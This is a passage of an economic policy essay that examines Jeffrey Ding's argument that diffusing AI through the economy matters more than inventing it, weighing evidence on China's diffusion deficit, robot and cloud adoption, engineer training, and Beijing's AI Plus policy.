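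The theory also treats each national economy as a unit, and Wei and Solingen doubt that this still works when supply chains cross so many borders. As an example, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a review of the book (Greene 2026), describes President Biden celebrating a new Arizona plant of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, with the head of Apple beside him. Apple sells phones worldwide but makes none itself. Taiwanese chips go into devices that other companies, many of them Taiwanese-owned, assemble in China or Malaysia. A country can have all the engineers it needs to apply a technology and still depend on a foreign supplier for the parts.

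Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks how governments know that a technology has spread. He retells a Russian story in which craftsmen skillfully fit tiny horseshoes to a mechanical flea made of English steel, but the flea can then no longer dance. It is easier to count how many machines have been bought than to measure how well they are used and maintained, and officials have reasons to overstate their success.

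### Does AI break the pattern?

Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is unlike earlier technologies, because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and its ability to replicate itself might drive its spread. Ding did not address that question in his reply, although everything he infers about AI from electricity and computers depends on the answer.

AI might do the work of the engineers who spread earlier technologies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI agents would become "drop-in remote workers" that companies could take on much like new employees. A knife maker in Chengdu could then ask an agent to choose the cameras, write the inspection software and explain it to the staff, so a shortage of engineers would hold the factory back much less. This would remove one of Ding's main reasons for favouring the United States,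 which he considers better placed to build the skill infrastructure for AI. Access to computing power, where America has a large lead, would matter more.

Somebody would still have to digitise the factory's records, decide who is liable when the software misses a flaw, and persuade a manager to reorganise the work. Ding's reply to Anthropic relied on delays of this kind. But the OpenAI engineers he cited needed their weekly clean-ups only for a while, which suggests that some of the adjustment may be quick. Rebuilding factories around the electric motor took decades, but an office that already works on computers has much less to change.

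The other possibility is that AI will speed up its own development, so that an early lead compounds. Aschenbrenner thought that automated AI research could squeeze a decade of progress into a year, and that a lead of mere months might then be decisive. A simple calculation shows why this would trouble Ding's theory. Suppose that a country's gain from AI equals the capability of its best systems multiplied by the share of its economy that uses them, and that capability doubles every d months. A country with a lead of L months then has an advantage of:

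2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI 1.41 times as capable as a rival's, and the rival can make up for that by using AI 41% more widely. But if capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable, which no realistic difference in adoption could offset.

The calculation overstates the leader's advantage in one respect. Once inspection software catches every flawed blade, a more capable model adds nothing to that task, so many businesses would gain little from being at the frontier. The calculation also assumes that the follower stays six months behind. Inventions crossed borders fairly easily in Ding's historical cases, and publishing open-weight models now has the same effect. But a company could keep its best system to itself and use it to build the next one, leaving its rivals with nothing to adopt.

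Ding's theory is therefore most reliable if AI keeps improving at a pace that businesses can roughly follow. He has conceded that self-improving AI could be different, but he has not said how fast it would have to improve before invention mattered more than adoption. Without that threshold, it is hard to know what evidence would change his mind.

### His advice to governments

Ding wants the United States to train many more people to apply AI, not only more elite researchers. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) also identifies education and training as the book's practical lesson. In the roundtable, Ding cited the workforce programmes in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which is better known for subsidising chip factories, as a good long-term investment if the government carries them out in full. He also wants support for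 small and medium-sized businesses, because they tend to adopt new technology later than large companies.

Ding thinks leading-sector theory has led Washington to worry too much about advanced technology leaking to China. He argues that the United States should at least not shut out Chinese students, who add to its supply of AI engineers. Some of them go home and add to China's supply instead, so the benefit to America depends on how many stay, which depends partly on American visa rules.

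The case for training engineers would weaken if AI agents took over much of their work. Helping small businesses would still make sense because, no matter how capable the agents became, the businesses would need money, usable data and someone willing to change how the work is done.

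## Does China spread technology less well than it invents it?

Ding's main measure of the diffusion deficit comes from the Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on dozens of indicators. In his February testimony to the USCC, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) sorted indicators from the 2020 edition into two groups and averaged each country's world ranks within each group.

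| Average world rank, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Difference | 33.4 | 15.0 |

The innovation group includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The diffusion group includes the strength of links between businesses and universities. By these averages, China had almost caught up with the United States at invention but was 20 places behind at diffusion.

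### Problems with the ranks

The United States also ranks lower on diffusion than on innovation, so part of China's gap probably comes from the choice of indicators. The index counts only a country's top three universities, and a country of 1.4 billion people is almost certain to have three good ones. Size helps much less on an indicator of how well ordinary companies work with universities. If America's drop of 15 places is normal for a large country, about 18 of China's 33 places remain unexplained.

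Average ranks also don't show how far apart countries' scores are. If forty countries score between 60 and 65 out of 100, a country can fall forty places by losing five points. Sorting the indicators into invention and diffusion also takes judgment. Links between companies and universities help spread known methods, but they also produce new ones, and Ding himself calls invention and diffusion "entangled, overlapping processes". The index measures those links by asking business executives for their opinions.

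China's rank of 47th is also less bad than it sounds, because dozens of the countries ahead of it were much richer. For its income, China was adopting technology about as well as expected, or better, and inventing it far better than expected. That gap is still a diffusion deficit by Ding's definition, but it doesn't necessarily mean that China's rise will stall. Ding accepts that countries that start behind can sometimes adopt technology faster than the pioneers.

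The gap between invention and diffusion in China was also measured before ChatGPT. China rose from 14th overall in the 2020 index to 10th in the 2025 edition, while the United States ranked third in both. The overall ranks do not show whether China improved at invention, diffusion or both.

### Factories and the cloud

Ding's other evidence concerns digital technology in general. He cites the ICT Development Index, in which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, ranks countries by their access to and use of information and communications technology. By his account, China ranked 83rd in the 2017 edition, 67 places behind the United States. The ITU ranked China 80th that year and the United States 16th, a gap of 64 places. China was 83rd in 2016, so Ding seems to have used the previous year's rank.

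The mistake matters less than what the index measures. It used indicators such as phone subscriptions, household internet access and years of schooling, but none for whether businesses used software. It is therefore weak evidence about the factories and offices that Ding's theory concerns. The rank was also out of date by September 2024, when he used it again in his essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, because the ITU had relaunched the index in 2023 with a new method that gives scores out of 100. China's scores have been in the 80s and America's in the 90s, which suggests a modest gap in connectivity.

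Citing Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020, Ding also said that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. His claim about robots is now out of date. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China had 97 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2017, compared with 200 in the United States. By 2023, China had 470 and the United States had 295. In 2024, Chinese factories installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots.

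But the figure of 470 is probably too high. China had about 1.76 million industrial robots in 2023, so the federation must have divided by roughly 37 million workers. Broader counts put China's manufacturing workforce above 100 million, which would give fewer than 180 robots per 10,000 workers and leave China behind the United States. Even so, Chinese factories have been adopting robots very quickly. Most of these robots repeat a programmed movement, such as a weld, so they are evidence about automation in general more than about AI.

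The evidence on cloud computing favours Ding. Companies that rent computing power over the internet can use AI without buying their own servers, so cloud services are one of the main ways for AI to reach small businesses. In his Senate testimony, Ding reported that American companies had an average cloud adoption rate of over 85% in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. In 2013, only 5% of small and medium-sized Chinese companies had used cloud hosting. China's cloud market has since grown quickly, by about a third in 2024 according to CAICT. But a few AI developers renting huge amounts of computing power could account for much of that growth, so it is not a reliable measure of how many companies use the cloud.

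Ding grants that China has deployed some technologies on a huge scale, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, but he considers them unrepresentative. Businesses can use either with little effort. A noodle shop can accept mobile payments by taping a printed code to the counter, but a factory that wants software to predict when its machines will fail has to install sensors, clean up years of records and retrain its staff. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding cites a Chinese report which found that in 2020 fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese companies had begun to use data-based predictions in their operations.

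The same essay connects the deficit to China's productivity slowdown. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after it. This is weak evidence of poor diffusion, though. Ding himself blames wasteful infrastructure spending for holding productivity back, and he notes that other economies slowed too.

### Can China train enough engineers?

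In Ding's theory, the supply of ordinary engineers matters most. He warns that China's huge number of computer science graduates is poor evidence of how well universities have taught them. He therefore counted the universities that met a minimum standard for AI education, which was to employ at least one researcher with at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities met the standard, compared with 29 Chinese ones.

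The result is hard to believe, because it implies that the United States had more than twenty times as many adequate universities per person as China. The data come from CSRankings, a website that began with American universities and relies on volunteers to update its lists of academics, so it may well have missed many Chinese universities. MacroPolo's count of NeurIPS authors showed a much smaller gap in the number of researchers. Chinese researchers may be concentrated in fewer universities, which would support Ding's point about breadth. But he also uses published research to judge teaching, and a provincial college could train good factory engineers without employing anyone who publishes at conferences.

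His figures on spending are more persuasive. In 2018, public spending on education was a smaller share of the economy in China than in Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, while spending on research and development was a far larger share. Ding also cites research suggesting that the government had neglected low rates of upper-secondary schooling, possibly because the education ministry overreported them. China has since tried to train more AI engineers. The ministry approved an undergraduate AI major in 2018, and about 500 universities now offer it, though many may teach it badly. A white paper by Baidu and Zhejiang University found that many universities lacked the computing power and data to give students practical experience.

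Ding argues that knowledge also moves too slowly between Chinese universities and companies. Between 2015 and 2019, the United States produced more than twice as many AI papers as China with co-authors from universities and companies. He told Johanna Costigan in a ChinaFile interview that the government was a bottleneck. He said that much research took place in state institutes, and that American law made it easier to turn university research into a start-up. He also said that Chinese AI companies were setting up laboratories in universities to fix the problem. The figures on joint papers end in 2019, so they cannot show whether this has worked.

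### Censorship and data rules

Ding also blames government controls. Internet censorship and rules that keep data inside China have made it harder for small businesses to use foreign cloud services or material stored on servers abroad. Large state-owned companies, worried about security, have hesitated to hand their data to cloud providers. In April 2023, regulators drafted rules that would have required generative AI developers to verify that their training data was true, which is nearly impossible for text scraped from the internet.

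Regulators later relaxed some of those requirements, and chatbots spread anyway. By June 2025, 515 million people in China had used generative AI, according to the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body. The rules on data probably do more harm than the rules on speech, because manufacturers often need to combine data from several places. State ownership can also speed adoption, since Beijing can tell a cautious state company to use AI.

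### Trying AI and relying on it

By 2024, Ding acknowledged that China's AI companies had become more competitive at invention, with some models beating their strongest Western rivals on certain tests, but he argued that the problem was now an "AI implementation gap". He quoted the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, which described an "impassable chasm" between large models and their use in industry. The models did poorly on specialised industrial tasks, companies found it expensive to adapt them, and buyers had no good way to compare the many products on sale.

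Ding said that this gap was not unique to China. He cited an April 2024 survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which found that only 7% of Americans and 1% of Japanese used ChatGPT every day. Many people in the six countries surveyed had tried generative AI only once or twice. China was not one of the six, so the survey does not show that it was behind.

Surveys that do compare the two countries give conflicting results. The software company SAS surveyed 1,600 business decision-makers around the world in 2024. In China 83% said their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% in the United States. But 24% of American respondents said they had fully implemented it, compared with 19% of Chinese respondents. Chinese companies seemed quicker to try the technology and slower to build it into their work, which is what Ding would expect.

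In a 2026 interview with the bank UBS, Ding said that surveys of AI use probably mislead more than they inform, because people interpret the question differently and embellish their answers. The wording of the question also matters. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked companies in its business survey whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it began asking whether they used AI in any business function, the share rose to about 17%.

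Estimates of AI use among the general public are also inconsistent. The official Chinese figure of 515 million users is more than a third of the population. But Microsoft, extrapolating mainly from activity on its own products, estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. Microsoft may well undercount China, where many people use AI on their phones through Chinese apps. The official figure may include people who have hardly used AI.

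Ding prefers to count job advertisements for people who can apply AI, and tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. China's National Data Administration reported that daily use in the country rose from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to over 30 trillion by the end of June 2025. This 300-fold increase in eighteen months suggests that China is not slow to adopt AI. The level of use is less impressive, since Google alone was then processing 980 trillion tokens a month for users around the world, or about 32 trillion a day, roughly as many as all of China. Both figures combine industrial uses, such as factory inspection, with personal uses, such as chatbots.

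Ding also points out that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for AI subscriptions, as the developers and investors in TMTpost's article complained. He thinks this is one reason why Chinese laboratories invest much less than American ones. But sales are a poor measure of how much AI is used in China, because the country's best models are free to download, and a company that runs DeepSeek on its own servers pays DeepSeek nothing.

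### AI Plus

In August 2025, the State Council issued its AI Plus policy to promote the use of AI in six areas, including industry, consumer products, public services and government. The policy sets targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. In December, eight ministries added a manufacturing plan that calls for 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 model applications by 2027. According to the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, the plan even sets targets for particular production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles.

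Ding's critics in Washington had mostly worried about Chinese inventions, but Beijing now has a policy for spreading technology, which Ding says is what matters. The policy's headline targets are a poor test of its success because it does not define "use". Smart devices include phones and cars, so China could pass 70% through ordinary consumer purchases even if its factories changed little. Officials with a target to meet also have a reason to count trials as adoption.

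Chen, a researcher at Harvard, argues with his colleague Meg Rithmire that China's institutions are well suited to deployment. The central government sets a goal, and local governments compete to meet it. State investors put money into companies that apply AI, large manufacturers such as BYD buy those companies' products, and fierce competition brings prices down. China built its electric-car and solar industries this way, though it built far more factories than it needed. Chen sees the same pattern starting in humanoid robots, where several makers have produced more than 1,000 machines.

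Electric cars and solar panels are weaker precedents for AI than they look. A driver can replace a petrol car with an electric one without reorganising anything, and a single industry can make the panels for the whole country. AI has to fit the work of thousands of different businesses. Chen also admits that humanoid robots still lack the dexterity of a human hand, and he thinks the technical problems could take five to ten years to solve. *LatePost* watched robots fumble with bearings and towels, which supports his caution.

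Online retail offers much better evidence that AI can help small Chinese businesses. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into its sellers' software in 2024. They had complete records of how each seller used the AI, and looked at sellers with annual sales below 5 million renminbi (about $700,000). They matched sellers that adopted the AI with similar ones that did not, and compared how their sales changed. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly because sellers received 47% more orders.

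The smallest sellers gained the most in proportion to their size. Adopters wrote fuller product descriptions, updated their listings more often and spent less staff time on each order. Barwick and colleagues also found that the AI enlarged the market rather than just moving customers between sellers. Sellers who chose to adopt might have been more ambitious to begin with, but a second statistical method meant to address this gave similar results.

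This counts against Ding's view that small businesses adopt technology late because they lack skilled staff. None of these sellers had to hire an AI engineer, because the platform's engineers had done the work once for everybody. If other platforms can do the same for accounting, logistics or factory maintenance, China's shortage of engineers will matter less. But the online shops were already digital, sold through the same software and kept their data in one place. A machine-parts workshop with paper records would be much harder to serve. The study also doesn't compare China with America, so it shows that AI can spread usefully among small Chinese businesses, but not that China is ahead.

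Workers could still slow AI Plus down. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (PBS News, August 2026) reported that AI was starting to reshape the job market, and that some economists thought state support for it might weaken the wider economy. Singer warns in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the policy could bring huge growth and social unrest. Chen adds that officials in the richest cities have little political reason to protect migrant workers, because many are registered as residents elsewhere. That probably makes AI easier to introduce at first, but officials may also notice discontent late.

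### Ding's view since 2025

More people now argue that China has the advantage in using AI. Eric Schmidt, who had called China a full peer of the United States in 2020, wrote with Selina Xu in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was fixated on superhuman AI while China concentrated on applying existing technology. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing on more than building the most powerful model, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of constraints on the industry. In March 2025, the host of Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* asked Ding whether China's strong technology companies and new enthusiasm for open source might be closing its diffusion deficit.

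Ding remained skeptical in 2026, telling UBS that it would be "very surprising for China to emerge as the leader" in spreading AI. He praised DeepSeek and China's best universities, but said that China was still far behind the United States in cloud computing and in the basic digitisation of business records. He gave no figures for either, and his published comparison of cloud use is from 2018.

His opinion of the United States has changed more. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he called for a national strategy for an "AI diffusion marathon" because, he argued, Washington was training for a sprint to artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration's AI plan identified slow adoption as a problem, but in a *South China Morning Post* interview, excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding compared this to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bled to death.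 He said the administration had done much more to harm America's ability to spread AI than to help it.

Ding worries most about restrictions on foreign students and talent, and about cuts to the universities and community colleges that train engineers. He still thinks the United States has "a much larger margin to fail" than China. But training takes years, so the effects of such cuts would appear slowly, and measures of AI use, which now favour America, would be among the last to reflect them.
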